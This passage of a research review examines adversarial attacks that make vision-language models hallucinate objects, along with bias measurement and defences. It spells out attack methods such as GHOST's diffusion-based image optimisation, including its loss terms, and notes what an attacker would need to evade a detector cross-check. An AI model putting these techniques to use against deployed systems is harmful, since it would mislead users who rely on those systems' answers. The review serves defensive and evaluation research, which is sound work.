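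These results all fit the co-occurrence theory, though the effects are modest. The first two would also appear if the editing simply made models say "no" more often, because the correct answer is "yes" for the skis and "no" for the snowboard. The editing might do this by leaving traces around the skis. Xu and colleagues used CLIP to check that the repainted region looked more like a bear and less like a person, but that check didn't cover the surroundings. Repainting the person as a different person would have shown how much the editing itself contributes. The third result also lacks a baseline, since nobody measured how often the models miss a painted-in bear in a forest.

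Xu and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more prone to such errors, and cite Qwen2.5-VL. It missed 27% of the painted-in objects, compared with 7% for the older LLaVA-NeXT. But Qwen2.5-VL was less affected than LLaVA-NeXT on the other two measures.

Text can also override a picture that the model has read correctly. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, asked models to fill the blank in sentences such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach", where the photograph shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. They counted a case as biased if the model gave a wrong word without the picture and the same wrong word with it. In biased cases, Gemma 3 4B still recognised the right evidence (for example, that someone is playing soccer) 92.9% of the time, compared with 98.7% in cases where the picture corrected the answer.

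It had much more trouble rejecting false statements, such as that the women are playing volleyball. It managed this in 16.1% of biased cases and 59.8% of the others. That comparison is partly circular, because a model that has put "volleyball" in the blank has already accepted the false statement. The researchers' measure of the language prior is more useful:

prior = P(wrong word) / (P(wrong word) + P(right word))

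The language prior is calculated from two probabilities that the model assigns using the text alone. If it gives "volleyball" 0.6 and "soccer" 0.15, the prior is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.15) = 0.8. In all five models tested on 2,839 items, a stronger prior was associated with fewer correct completions. The study used undisturbed images, so it did not test attacks. But its results imply that an attack could increase reliance on the language prior without hiding any object, and a count of missed and invented objects might not detect that.

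### A measure of amplification under attack

POPE's three lists make it possible to look for amplification of dataset bias in attacked models. Models usually do best on the random list, and the distance to the other two indicates how much they favour common or co-occurring objects:

bias gap = accuracy on the random list − accuracy on the popular or co-occurring list

amplification = bias gap with attacked pictures − bias gap with clean pictures

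If a model scores 85% and 80% on clean pictures and 70% and 60% on attacked ones, the gap grows from 5 points to 10, so the amplification is 5 points. An attack that lowers both scores by the same number of points, even a large number, has an amplification of zero.

Yu and colleagues did not calculate bias gaps in *ORCA*, but they published the scores needed to do so for three undefended models. They used 300 questions per list and two feature attacks, Adversarial Illusions and AttackVLM. The table shows the gaps calculated from their scores, in percentage points.

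| Model | List compared with random | Clean | Adversarial Illusions | AttackVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | Popular | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl | Co-occurring | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Popular | 3.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Co-occurring | 5.0 | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Popular | 4.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Co-occurring | 4.7 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

The gap grew in three of the twelve comparisons, all with MiniGPT-4, stayed the same in one, and shrank in the other eight. The average amplification is −0.7 points.

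The gap can shrink without any drop in bias, because a model that can't tell present objects from absent ones has no gap, whatever its preferences. Under both attacks, mPLUG-Owl had an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 66.67 on the popular list, the result of answering "yes" to every question. It was already close to this on clean pictures, where its accuracy of 51.33% and F1 of 67.26 on the same list mean that it said "yes" to all 150 present objects and 146 of the 150 absent ones.

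Accuracy and F1 together also show how often each model reported an absent object. The next table gives these rates in percent, assuming that half of the questions on each list were about absent objects, as in POPE's standard design.

| Model | Pictures | Random | Popular | Co-occurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | Clean | 92.0 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl | Adversarial Illusions | 97.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
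| mPLUG-Owl | AttackVLM | 98.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Clean | 30.0 | 40.7 | 46.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Adversarial Illusions | 62.0 | 74.7 | 71.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | AttackVLM | 52.7 | 72.0 | 70.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Clean | 5.3 | 14.0 | 14.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Adversarial Illusions | 6.7 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | AttackVLM | 0.0 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

Qwen-VL-Chat responded to the attacks much as LLaVA-1.5 responded to noise. It missed 14% of the objects present in clean pictures and about a third of those in attacked pictures, and the attacks also made it report fewer common objects that were absent. Its bias gap shrank because it became less likely to answer "yes".

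MiniGPT-4, by contrast, answered "yes" far more often for absent objects of every kind. Under Adversarial Illusions, its rate of "yes" answers rose by 32 points for random absent objects, 34 for popular ones and 25 for co-occurring ones. These increases show little preference for common objects. The bias gap for the popular list did grow by 5 points, but most of that growth came from questions about present objects, which also count towards accuracy. MiniGPT-4's success on those questions varied between the lists.

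Under AttackVLM, the rate for popular objects rose by 31 points and the rate for random ones by 23. This 8-point gap is the strongest evidence of amplification in the data, but it is weak. With 150 absent objects per list, the gap has a standard error of about 8 points if the answers are independent, so chance could easily produce it. The rate for co-occurring objects rose only one point more than the rate for random ones.

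The same study also includes captions of 50 pictures from AMBER, a benchmark with a preset list of plausible hallucinations. One AMBER score is the share of all mentioned objects that are on this list, and it should rise if attacks push models towards familiar mistakes. It fell in five of six combinations of model and attack. For mPLUG-Owl under Adversarial Illusions, it dropped from 16.7% to 10.6%, while the share of mentioned objects that were invented rose slightly, from 23.2% to 24.5%. The model's invented objects had become less typical, perhaps because some of them came from the content that the attack added.

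The same calculation isn't possible for the sink attack, which a survey describes as amplifying dataset bias, because Wang and colleagues tested it on captions and OK-VQA instead of POPE. A proper test would need more than 300 questions per list and a comparison with random noise. It should also record the model's scores for "yes" and "no", since these can differ between common and rare objects even when all the answers are the same. It should leave out questions about whatever the attacker put into the picture, because a "yes" to those would only show that the attack worked.

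### Social stereotypes

None of this applies to social bias, which POPE and CHAIR don't measure. *Counterfactually Measuring and Eliminating Social Bias in Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Wang and Sang, 2022) uses adversarial images as a tool for measuring gender stereotypes, such as whether a model associates shopping with women. Comparing photographs of women and men shopping is unreliable because the shops and backgrounds also differ, and these can affect the answer more than gender does.

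Their method, CounterBias, therefore keeps the photograph. It alters the pixels within a small budget until the model takes the woman for a man, and then checks how the probability of "shopping" has changed:

bias = change in P(activity) / change in P(gender)

Suppose the perturbation lowers the probability of "woman" from 0.9 to 0.1 and the probability of "shopping" from 0.6 to 0.5. The bias is the change for "shopping" divided by the change for "woman", or −0.1 / −0.8 = 0.125. The positive sign means the model links shopping with women. Dividing by the change for "woman" corrects for perturbations that only partly flip the gender. The method can also swap "woman" for "man" in the caption, with or without changing the image.

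The researchers tested ALBEF, TCL and ViLT, older models that fill in a missing word in a caption. They used about 24,000 image-text pairs covering 52 activities and 13 occupations. When they changed the person's gender in both the picture and the caption, the measured bias averaged 8% to 11% for activities and 12% to 14% for occupations. Changing only the picture had a larger effect than changing only the caption.

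The direction of the bias mostly matched human stereotypes. The researchers asked 100 people about each of the 52 activities, and for 19 activities at least 90 people agreed on a male or female stereotype. The study has no control perturbation, such as one that changes the apparent weather, so some of the effect may come from general damage to the picture. If a perturbation only made "shopping" harder to recognise, the formula would link shopping with women in pictures of women and with men in pictures of men. These errors cancel out only if there are about as many pictures of women as of men.

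Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of ALBEF to give the same predictions for the original and the flipped pictures and captions. This cut the measured bias for activities from 13.0% to 7.0%, with little change in how well the model matched images to text. When they applied CounterBias to animals and backgrounds, they found that ALBEF linked both horses and cows with grass, so the method can measure co-occurrence as well as stereotypes.

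CounterBias deliberately changes gender through its perturbation and measures an association that the model had already learned, so it doesn't show that attacks amplify stereotypes. Studies that swap the person in a picture with an image editor or generator have the same limit, because they compare answers about different people but don't necessarily use attacked pictures. Amplification is a change in the association itself, so measuring it requires comparing answers about different people on both clean and attacked pictures.

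None of the attack studies covered so far has done this. A direct test could take pictures of men and women in the same white coat and apply an attack that isn't aimed at gender. If a model answers "nurse" for 40% of the women and 25% of the men on clean pictures, the gap is 15 points. If the attack raises those figures to 50% and 30%, the gap grows to 20 points, so the attack has amplified the stereotype by 5 points. The gap could also shrink, because an attack that stops the model from recognising a person's gender would stop it from applying the stereotype.

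## Ordinary-looking images generated to cause hallucination

Most of the attacks covered so far hide small changes in a photograph. An attacker can also change a picture openly, as long as a person would still see that the object the model is meant to report is absent. *GHOST* (Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) does this with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. One of the original photographs shows a banana on a plate. In the redrawn version, the banana's stem looks a little like the edge of a knife, and models that correctly detected no knife in the original now report one. The attack worked on about 30% of photographs. The published examples suggest that it relies more on such lookalikes than on objects that usually appear together.

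Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) defined this kind of attack for classifiers in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. A realistic image is an unrestricted adversarial example if the classifier labels it differently from how a person would. This definition has no perturbation budget, so even an unaltered photograph counts if the classifier mislabels it. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), newer attacks of this kind edit an image's meaning or attributes, typically with a generative model. A survey by Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, lists ten papers on diffusion and attacks against vision-language models.

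### Contradicting the scene

An earlier method edits a scene so that it conflicts with what the model expects. Wu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *AUTOHALLUSION*, first use text alone to find out which objects the model associates with a scene. They then edit the picture in one of three ways:

- Paste in an object that doesn't belong, such as a cooking pot in an office, which the model may overlook.
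- Paste in one of two objects that go together, such as a coffee maker and coffee beans, and ask about the other.
- Remove an object that the rest of the scene strongly suggests, and ask whether it is there.

The researchers report success rates of 97.7% on generated scenes and 98.7% on real photographs. However, they asked several questions about each picture and counted it as a success if any answer was wrong or contradicted another. A model that got 30% of questions wrong at random would make at least one error on 97% of pictures if asked ten questions about each. GPT-4V answered 66% of questions correctly on the benchmark built from these pictures.

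Comparing different inserted objects is more informative. GPT-4V wrongly answered that the object was absent in 62.0% of cases when it was out of place, 50.5% when it was random and 27.5% when it suited the scene. How well an object fits the scene therefore affects whether the model reports it, but these errors are missed objects, not invented ones. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the objects are visibly pasted in.

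Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, had GPT-4V describe pictures likely to cause errors and DALL-E 3 draw them. GPT-4V's accuracy was 74.5% on the initial photographs and 38.3% on the generated pictures. The method does not use the target model's gradients, so it depends on guessing well what will mislead the model.

### How GHOST builds a picture

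GHOST uses gradients to optimise an image's CLIP embedding instead of its pixels. This embedding is a single vector that summarises the image's content, and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion unCLIP can generate an image from it. The target model takes visual tokens from its own encoder as input, so GHOST trains a small network, the mapper Π, to predict those tokens from the CLIP embedding. The attack can then compute gradients without running the diffusion model at every step.

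The mapper loses some information. When GPT-4 rated the models' answers, those based on mapped tokens scored 76% as high as those based on real pictures for Qwen2.5-VL, and 55% as high for LLaVA-v1.6.

If c is the vector being optimised and c₀ is the original picture's vector, the attack minimises

L_adv + λ_clip · L_clip + λ_reg · L_reg

The first term misleads the model:

L_adv = −log P("Yes" | question, Π(c))

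The question asks whether the object is in the image, and its wording varies from step to step. The second term keeps the object absent:

L_clip = cos(c, text vector of the object)

The text vector blends phrases such as "a photo of a knife" with real captions that mention knives. The third term keeps the new vector near the original:

L_reg = ‖c − c₀‖²

For Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-v1.6, λ_clip is 15 and λ_reg is 10. Suppose a change to the vector raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.1 to 0.8, lowering the first term of the loss by 2.08. If the change also raises the similarity to "knife" by 0.05 and the squared distance by 0.1, the penalties rise by 0.75 and 1.0, so the total loss still falls by 0.33. If the similarity rose by 0.10 instead, the total loss would rise. The search therefore favours cues that the target model treats as evidence of a knife but that CLIP doesn't match closely with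 the word.

Once the probability of "Yes" reaches 0.8, the diffusion model generates the image. It starts from a partly noised version of the original, which preserves much of the layout, and makes up to four attempts. An attempt succeeds if the target model reports the object and a separate object detector, OWLv2, does not find it. The whole process takes about ten seconds per photograph on one graphics card.

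GHOST doesn't limit how far a pixel may change. Its images scored 0.61 on the similarity measure SSIM, compared with at least 0.94 for the object-hiding attack BCR. People rated the naturalness of GHOST images at 3.55 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for plain redraws by the same diffusion model. The study didn't include real photographs, so the ratings show only that GHOST images look about as natural as the diffusion model's ordinary output.

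### Success rates and the comparison with DASH

The researchers chose ten kinds of object from MSCOCO. For each, they took the 1,000 photographs without a label for the object that CLIP rated most similar to the object's name. They left out any photograph in which the model already reported the object.

| Model | Already answered "yes" | Photographs attacked | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
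| Qwen2.5-VL | 577 | 9,423 | 2,816 | 29.9% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 1,214 | 8,786 | 2,468 | 28.1% |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 1,111 | 8,889 | 2,880 | 32.4% |

With Qwen2.5-VL, success ranged from 18% for clocks to 43% for bottles. On a second collection, ObjectNet, it averaged 28%.

GLM-4.1V-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it still hallucinated. In one case, its reasoning included a description of a large orange object with red spots, a question about whether this was a carrot, and the conclusion that it was. The attack had a higher success rate on this model, but the researchers also used much weaker penalties (0.5 and 1.5) and a lower threshold for "Yes", so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes a model easier to fool. As a group, the images generated for this model also differed more from the originals than plain redraws did.

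The paper contrasts these rates with "around 1%" for earlier data-driven searches. It tested one such search, *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), which looks for existing photographs that make a model report an absent object. One version has a language model write search phrases. The other optimises a generated picture and retrieves real photographs that resemble it. On the web-scale collection it was designed for, DASH found more than 950,000 such images for three models.

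When Yazdan Parast and colleagues ran DASH on 118,000 MSCOCO photographs, each run found between 42 and 153 that caused hallucination, or about 0.1%. They note that DASH was built for a different goal. The rates also have different denominators, because DASH's covers the whole collection, while GHOST started from the most promising photographs, 6% to 12% of which already produced a "yes" before being altered.

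Some of those answers were probably correct, since MSCOCO's labels miss objects. Augustin and colleagues checked 137 apparent hallucinations on POPE and found that 26% of the pictures contained the object and another 23% were ambiguous. Even if we discount half of the "yes" answers, searching the same photographs would have succeeded 3% to 6% of the time. That would make GHOST's advantage five- to tenfold rather than several hundredfold.

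A more useful baseline would be plain redraws of the same photographs, made without optimisation. For Qwen2.5-VL, the diffusion model drew 31,081 pictures to get 2,816 successes, a rate of 9% per picture. If a plain redraw fooled Qwen2.5-VL 3% of the time, at least one of four attempts would succeed for about 11% of photographs. The optimisation seems to matter, because vectors with a higher probability of "Yes" led to pictures that fooled the model more often. But the paper doesn't report how often plain redraws fool it.

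### Is the object really absent?

Forty people looked at samples of the successful images and said whether they saw the object. They said yes in 11.0% of votes on images made for LLaVA-v1.6 and 13.7% on those made for Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 91.2% on control images that contained the object. Most of the images therefore seem to cause real hallucinations. The study had no control images without the object, so some of the yes votes may have been careless mistakes. It also didn't cover the images made for GLM, which were generated with the weakest penalty for drawing the object.

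A stricter test discarded any image in which at least one of four detectors found the object. Success on Qwen2.5-VL was then 22.7%.

The researchers also tried five questions about attributes and relations, such as whether a vase is transparent or a boat is near the shore. The average success rate was 32.2%, but this test had no detector or human check. The diffusion model may, for example, have moved the boat closer to the shore, which would make "yes" correct.

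### Lookalikes, settings and features peculiar to one model

The paper shows eight of Qwen2.5-VL's mistakes with the model's explanations. In five of them, the model describes something with roughly the right shape. It took a fire hydrant for a traffic light with a yellow housing on a pole, and a toothbrush for a knife with a handle and a blade. In two others, it cites the setting. It took a kitchen for the inside of a boat with a steering wheel, and a cat beside some suitcases to be on a bus. The last mistake, a toilet reported in a room with sinks, could belong to either group. The researchers chose these examples, and a model's explanation may not reflect what caused its answer.

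Learned associations can lead models to report an object even when nothing in the image resembles it. In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) masked objects in photographs and kept about 800 images in which all the models they used for selection still tended to describe the missing object. Typical examples were a boat at a waterfront and a train on a railway. LLaVA-1.5 reported the masked object in 52.2% of yes/no answers and 68.6% of descriptions. These rates are high partly because the researchers selected images that fooled the models. The mask also reveals that something is missing. Still, different models made the same mistakes, as the co-occurrence theory predicts.

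If GHOST relied mainly on quirks of one model, its images should rarely fool others. The table shows how often they did, in percent.

| Model tested | Images made for Qwen2.5-VL | Images made for LLaVA-v1.6 | Images made for GLM-4.1V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | – | 52.6 | 63.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 62.2 | – | 57.1 |
| GLM-4.1V | 72.0 | 50.5 | – |
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 50.5 | 63.8 |
| Aya | 71.1 | 54.4 | 67.6 |
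| Llama 3.2 | 65.8 | 49.7 | 69.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.6 | 42.8 | 53.8 |

There is no baseline for the original photographs on the other four models. The three source models answered "yes" 6% to 12% of the time on these photographs, which gives a rough estimate of the baseline, and the transfer rates are far higher. Most of the cues therefore seem to be shared between models.

Some of these images may still be specific to one model. Bus images generated for Qwen2.5-VL fooled GLM 85% of the time but LLaVA-v1.6 only 50%, while its knife images fooled GLM 53% of the time and LLaVA-v1.6 65%. DASH found photographs with an understandable association, such as fireboats that led a model to report a water cannon, but also photographs with no obvious association with the object reported. For example, LLaVA-NeXT reported dams in pictures of cartoon frogs, bare feet and a park bench.

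Lookalikes may also explain why GHOST's images transfer better than DASH's. Llama 3.2 wrongly reported the object in 9% to 15% of DASH's photographs and in 50% to 69% of GHOST's images. DASH accepts a photograph only if the detector's confidence that it shows the object is below 0.1, while GHOST accepts images below 0.5, so its images can contain shapes that look more like the object.

Transfer between models doesn't show whether a hallucination comes from a lookalike or from an association with the setting, because either could cause hallucinations in several models. A better test would be to paint over the altered stem or hydrant and leave the rest of the image unchanged. If the model stopped reporting the object, the lookalike was responsible; otherwise, the setting was probably enough to cause the hallucination.

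### Training on the images

Yazdan Parast and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on 1,500 GHOST images and 1,500 generated images that did contain the objects. Both sets were synthetic, so the model couldn't learn to answer "no" just because an image was artificial. Its score on POPE's random list rose from 88.7 to 93.2, but the researchers also used POPE to choose among several trained versions, which makes the gain look larger than it would on new questions. On 1,000 pictures with short captions, CHAIR-s fell from 3.8% to 2.9%, a difference of about nine captions. The caption quality score dropped slightly, from 72.8 to 71.5. The researchers don't report whether GHOST could still fool the fine-tuned model, which matters most for defence.

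Two other studies tested their trained models on new images of the kind used in training. Training on DASH's photographs raised PaliGemma's accuracy on a separate set from 56.4% to 68.0% but lowered its POPE accuracy from 87.2% to 86.4%. Training on masked pictures lowered LLaVA-1.5's error rates on Yang and colleagues' test from 52.2% to 28.1% for yes/no questions and from 68.6% to 18.8% for descriptions. *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* uses generated images to help reduce hallucination without training on them directly. It uses 25,000 pictures redrawn from altered captions to find directions in the model's features that are associated with hallucination.

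### Why defences against small perturbations don't apply

Noise filters are designed to remove a small disturbance added to a clean picture. In *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) add random noise until the encoder's output stabilises, then clean the picture with a diffusion model. They prove that enough noise restores the original classification under certain conditions. The amount needed grows with the size of the disturbance, and the guarantee does not hold if the disturbance is too large.

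In a GHOST image, the misleading cue is part of what the picture shows, such as a banana stem shaped like a blade. A filter that restores a natural-looking banana would probably leave that stem in place. Yazdan Parast and colleagues didn't test such filters, so this is an inference from how the filters work. A filter strong enough to blur the stem might remove the cue, but it would blur real knives too.

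Training on small perturbations has a similar limit. It makes an encoder give nearly the same output for a photograph and slightly altered copies of it, but a redrawn picture can differ from the photograph by much more. Song and colleagues attacked two handwritten-digit classifiers that were mathematically guaranteed to misread at most 35.0% and 5.8% of images when each pixel changed by up to 0.1. They generated new digits that the classifiers misread, and people still recognised 86.6% and 88.8% of these as the intended digit. The guarantees remained valid because they didn't cover newly drawn digits.

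Checking the vision-language model's answer against an object detector should work better against GHOST in its current form. In every successful image, OWLv2 failed to find the object, so comparing its output with the model's answer would reveal the conflict. To evade this check, an attacker would need a cue that fools both the model and the detector but that people still don't mistake for the object.

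## Perturbations that reduce hallucination

The methods used to push a model towards a wrong answer could also push it towards the right one, but this would require knowing the right answer in advance. *Poison as Cure* (NeurIPS 2025) tries to make answers more faithful without that knowledge. Its method, visual adversarial perturbation (VAP), changes each pixel value by at most 2 levels out of 255. On eight open models, it raised accuracy on POPE's yes/no questions by about one percentage point. The researchers attribute the gain to weaker reliance on patterns from the training data, but their results give this explanation little support.

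### Comparing a model's answers with each other

VAP compares three texts that the model writes:

- Answer: its reply to the user's question about the altered picture.
- Description: what it writes about the altered picture when given no question.
- Noisy description: what it writes, again without a question, about a copy of the original with a lot of random noise.

CLIP's text encoder turns each text into a vector, and the dot product of two vectors gives their similarity S. VAP looks for the perturbation that maximises

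w₁ · S(answer, description) − w₂ · S(answer, noisy description) − w₃ · S(description, noisy description)

The part with w₁ rewards agreement between the answer and the model's unprompted description, because the question may have suggested an object. The other two parts push the answer and the description away from what the model writes about the noisy copy. They assume, as VCD does, that noise makes a model rely more on its priors.

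Suppose the three similarities are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.75. With all weights set to 1, as they are for LLaVA-1.5, the score is −0.65. A perturbation that changes the similarities to 0.84, 0.68 and 0.71 raises the score to −0.55.

The score rewards agreement with the description, whether or not the description is true. If the description includes an invented chair, the score rewards the answer "yes, there is a chair". The score also needs answers that contain more than a bare "yes" or "no". LLaVA-OneVision tends to give such bare answers, which the researchers say makes optimisation difficult, and it had the smallest average gain of the eight models.

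### Ten random patterns in place of a gradient

The score depends on finished text, so VAP can't easily compute a gradient through the model. It estimates one from the answers:

gradient ≈ (1 / Nβ) · Σ [L(x + βγₙ) − L(x)] · γₙ

Here L is the score, each γₙ is a random noise pattern, N is 10 and β is 8/255. If adding one pattern raises the score by 0.10 and adding another lowers it by 0.05, VAP adds the first pattern and subtracts the second with half the weight. It then limits the combined change to at most 2 levels per pixel value, and the model answers the question again using the altered image. Because VAP needs only the model's answers, it could in principle work on a commercial model.

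Ten patterns are very few for estimating the gradient. An image for LLaVA-1.5 has 338,688 values, so the estimate would typically have a cosine similarity of about √(10 / 338,688), or 0.005, with the true gradient. The finished perturbation is close to random noise, slightly biased toward patterns that happened to raise the score.

### Gains on eight models

The table shows POPE accuracy on unaltered pictures, in percent, and the gain from VAP in percentage points.

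| Model | Random | Gain | Popular | Gain | Co-occurring | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 88.97 | +1.03 | 85.57 | +1.10 | 79.80 | +1.17 |
| InstructBLIP | 88.13 | +0.87 | 83.30 | +0.76 | 81.33 | +0.70 |
| InternVL2 | 85.14 | +1.16 | 84.11 | +2.07 | 82.00 | +2.81 |
| InternVL2-MPO | 88.68 | +1.52 | 87.51 | +1.57 | 86.28 | +1.85 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 88.70 | +0.60 | 86.80 | +0.80 | 86.47 | +0.66 |
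| Qwen2-VL | 90.60 | +0.56 | 88.13 | +0.97 | 86.27 | +1.03 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 89.53 | +0.34 | 88.30 | +0.63 | 87.17 | +0.59 |
| Ovis1.6 | 88.96 | +0.63 | 87.96 | +0.48 | 86.22 | +0.63 |
| Average | 88.59 | +0.84 | 86.46 | +1.05 | 84.44 | +1.18 |

One percentage point of accuracy equals 30 questions. The largest reported gain, 2.81 points for InternVL2, is probably too high. The precision and recall reported for the same test imply that accuracy before VAP was 82.9%, not the reported 82.0%, which would make the gain about 1.8 points.

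All 24 differences are positive, which is very unlikely by chance alone. But the researchers chose the weights and noise level separately for each model, and they don't mention using a separate set of questions for this tuning. In a test on InternVL2, changing one weight at a time moved accuracy between 86.7% and 88.1%, a range as large as most of the gains. The same setting appears three times in that test, with accuracies of 87.79%, 87.92% and 88.09%, so gains of a few tenths of a point are close to the variation between runs. The paper has no error bars because repeated runs would have required too many resources.

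Errors in POPE's labels are also large compared with these gains. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) relabelled the benchmark's 500 pictures and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. With the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B dropped from first to tenth of 17 models by average F1. *SpecLook* (2026) used the corrected labels to regrade 234 POPE answers originally marked wrong, and found that 137 were right and 41 concerned ambiguous questions. The VAP evaluation used its own sample of 500 MSCOCO pictures, so its error rate may differ, but it relied on the same annotations.

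In captions of 1,000 pictures, the share that mentioned an invented object fell for every model and both prompts, by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points, or one to nine captions. The captions were very short (the paper gives a limit of 30 characters, presumably meaning words or tokens), so the models had few chances to invent anything. Two tables give different results for what appears to be the same test of LLaVA-1.5, with the share falling from 6.9% to 6.5% in one and to 6.1% in the other.

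The gains were larger on AMBER, where the researchers tested four models. The share of answers with a hallucination fell from 35.4% to 29.9% for LLaVA-1.5, from 57.3% to 54.1% for Qwen2-VL, from 68.8% to 65.8% for InternVL2 and from 9.5% to 9.0% for DeepSeek-VL2. All four also mentioned slightly more of the objects in the pictures, so the models did not reduce errors by saying less.

### Random noise and the direction of the change

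The researchers compared VAP with Gaussian noise of the same nominal strength on POPE's co-occurring list. Accuracy was 0.7 to 3.7 points lower with noise than with VAP, with an average gap of 1.6 points. VAP raised average accuracy by 1.2 points over unaltered images, so noise lowered it by only about 0.4 points.

VAP's perturbation and the Gaussian noise may not have been equally strong in practice. VAP's perturbation is a weighted sum of random patterns, so at equal size it should disturb a picture about as much as Gaussian noise does. But pictures with VAP scored 0.96 to 0.97 on the similarity measure SSIM, compared with 0.90 to 0.91 for those with Gaussian noise. VAP's formula has no sign step to push pixel changes to the limit, so its changes may have been much smaller than the limit. A better control would combine the same ten patterns with shuffled weights and scale the result to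 the same size as VAP's perturbation. If the shuffled version reduced hallucination as much, the optimisation would have contributed nothing.

If VAP's gains are real, tiny changes to an image can increase or reduce hallucination, depending on the objective used to create them. Attacks have the stronger effect, though. VMA controlled yes/no answers almost completely with a budget of 4/255. An attacker can optimize for a known wrong answer, while VAP can only use the model's agreement with itself as a guide. Larger perturbations don't help VAP either. On InternVL2, accuracy fell below that of unaltered images once the limit reached 16 levels.

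*SHIELD* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses an adversarial perturbation to reduce hallucination. It first has the model caption the picture, then optimises a perturbation that makes CLIP's vector for the picture less similar to that caption. While the model answers, SHIELD subtracts the word scores for the attacked picture from those for the clean one, as VCD does with a noisy picture. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 48.8% to 36.6% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 49.2% to 28.9% for Qwen-VL. SHIELD also reweights the visual tokens and subtracts the encoder's average response to pure noise, so these results don't show how much the perturbation contributed.

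### Does VAP weaken training-data bias?

The researchers report that VAP's largest improvements came on the co-occurring list, and they take this as evidence that it reduces bias from training. When measured by accuracy, the gain was clearly largest on that list for only four of the eight models. The average gain was 0.34 points larger on the co-occurring list than on the random one, or about 0.2 points after correcting InternVL2's figure.

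Even that difference can't all come from bias. Neuhaus and Hein note that the questions about present objects are the same on all three lists, yet with VAP, LLaVA-1.5 recognised 0.6 points more of these objects on the random and popular lists and 1.3 points more on the co-occurring list. A difference between lists on these questions is presumably variation between runs.

Bias should affect how often models report absent objects. The next table gives this rate, calculated from the published precision and recall and averaged over the eight models.

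| Absent objects | Unaltered | With VAP | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 3.2% | 0.8 | 20% |
| Popular | 8.0% | 7.0% | 1.0 | 13% |
| Co-occurring | 12.2% | 11.2% | 0.9 | 8% |

In percentage points, the improvement is nearly the same for random, popular and co-occurring objects. In relative terms, it is largest for random objects, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the researchers' explanation were right. The relative figures are less reliable because label errors and ambiguous cases are more common among popular and co-occurring objects, where some answers counted as mistakes are correct. Neither column shows a clearly larger improvement for the objects that training would favour.

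About half of the accuracy gain came from recognising objects that were present but that the models had previously missed. The researchers say that VAP significantly reduced "yes" answers, but on POPE the average share of "yes" answers changed by no more than 0.1 points, because VAP added about as many correct ones as it removed false ones. This counts in VAP's favour, since it did more than shift the balance between "yes" and "no". The effect looks more like a small general improvement in recognition than a correction of one bias.

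BEAF, another benchmark, is a more direct test. The model answers a question about an object in a photograph, then answers it again after an image editor has removed the object. A model that relies on context should keep answering "yes". The two models most prone to this error hardly improved with VAP. LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" for 60.74% of removed objects without VAP and 60.72% with it, and InstructBLIP's rate fell from 50.73% to 50.59%. Some newer models improved more, by up to 1.76 points for InternVL2-MPO.

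The researchers' best evidence comes from AMBER's list of plausible hallucinations. Objects on this list fell from 5.7% to 4.9% of the objects Qwen2-VL mentioned, and from 8.4% to 7.5% of those InternVL2 mentioned. These are relative drops of 14% and 11%, while the share of answers with any hallucination fell by only 6% and 4%. The comparison is imperfect because one score counts objects and the other counts whole answers.

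Removing parts of the objective gave mixed results. On InternVL2 with co-occurring objects, rewarding agreement between answer and description alone raised accuracy from the reported 82.00% to 83.07%. The two parts that use the noisy copy, which are meant to counter bias, reached only 82.66% without the agreement reward. All three together reached 84.81%, so the noisy copy may help when combined with that reward. But it might do so without affecting bias if the model describes the noisy copy as a blur rather than as a scene full of common objects.

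SHIELD asked LLaVA-1.5 the questions from POPE's random list with pure noise as the image, and the model often said "yes" to cars, chairs and tables. This fits the idea that the model falls back on common objects, but Huang and colleagues counted occurrences, and the counts could be higher for common objects because the questions mention them more often.

The slides for *Poison as Cure* describe VAP as shifting the model's attention towards the image and away from priors in the text. The paper reports no attention weights to support this claim.

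### Cost per picture and transfer

VAP depends on both the image and the question, so for each pair the model writes 23 texts before the final answer, three at the start and two for each of the ten patterns. The researchers report that this adds 298 milliseconds to InternVL2's usual 160 on an A100 graphics card, but writing 23 texts one after another at 160 milliseconds each would take about 3.7 seconds. Running them in parallel would take less time but the same amount of computation, and the researchers don't explain how they measured the time.

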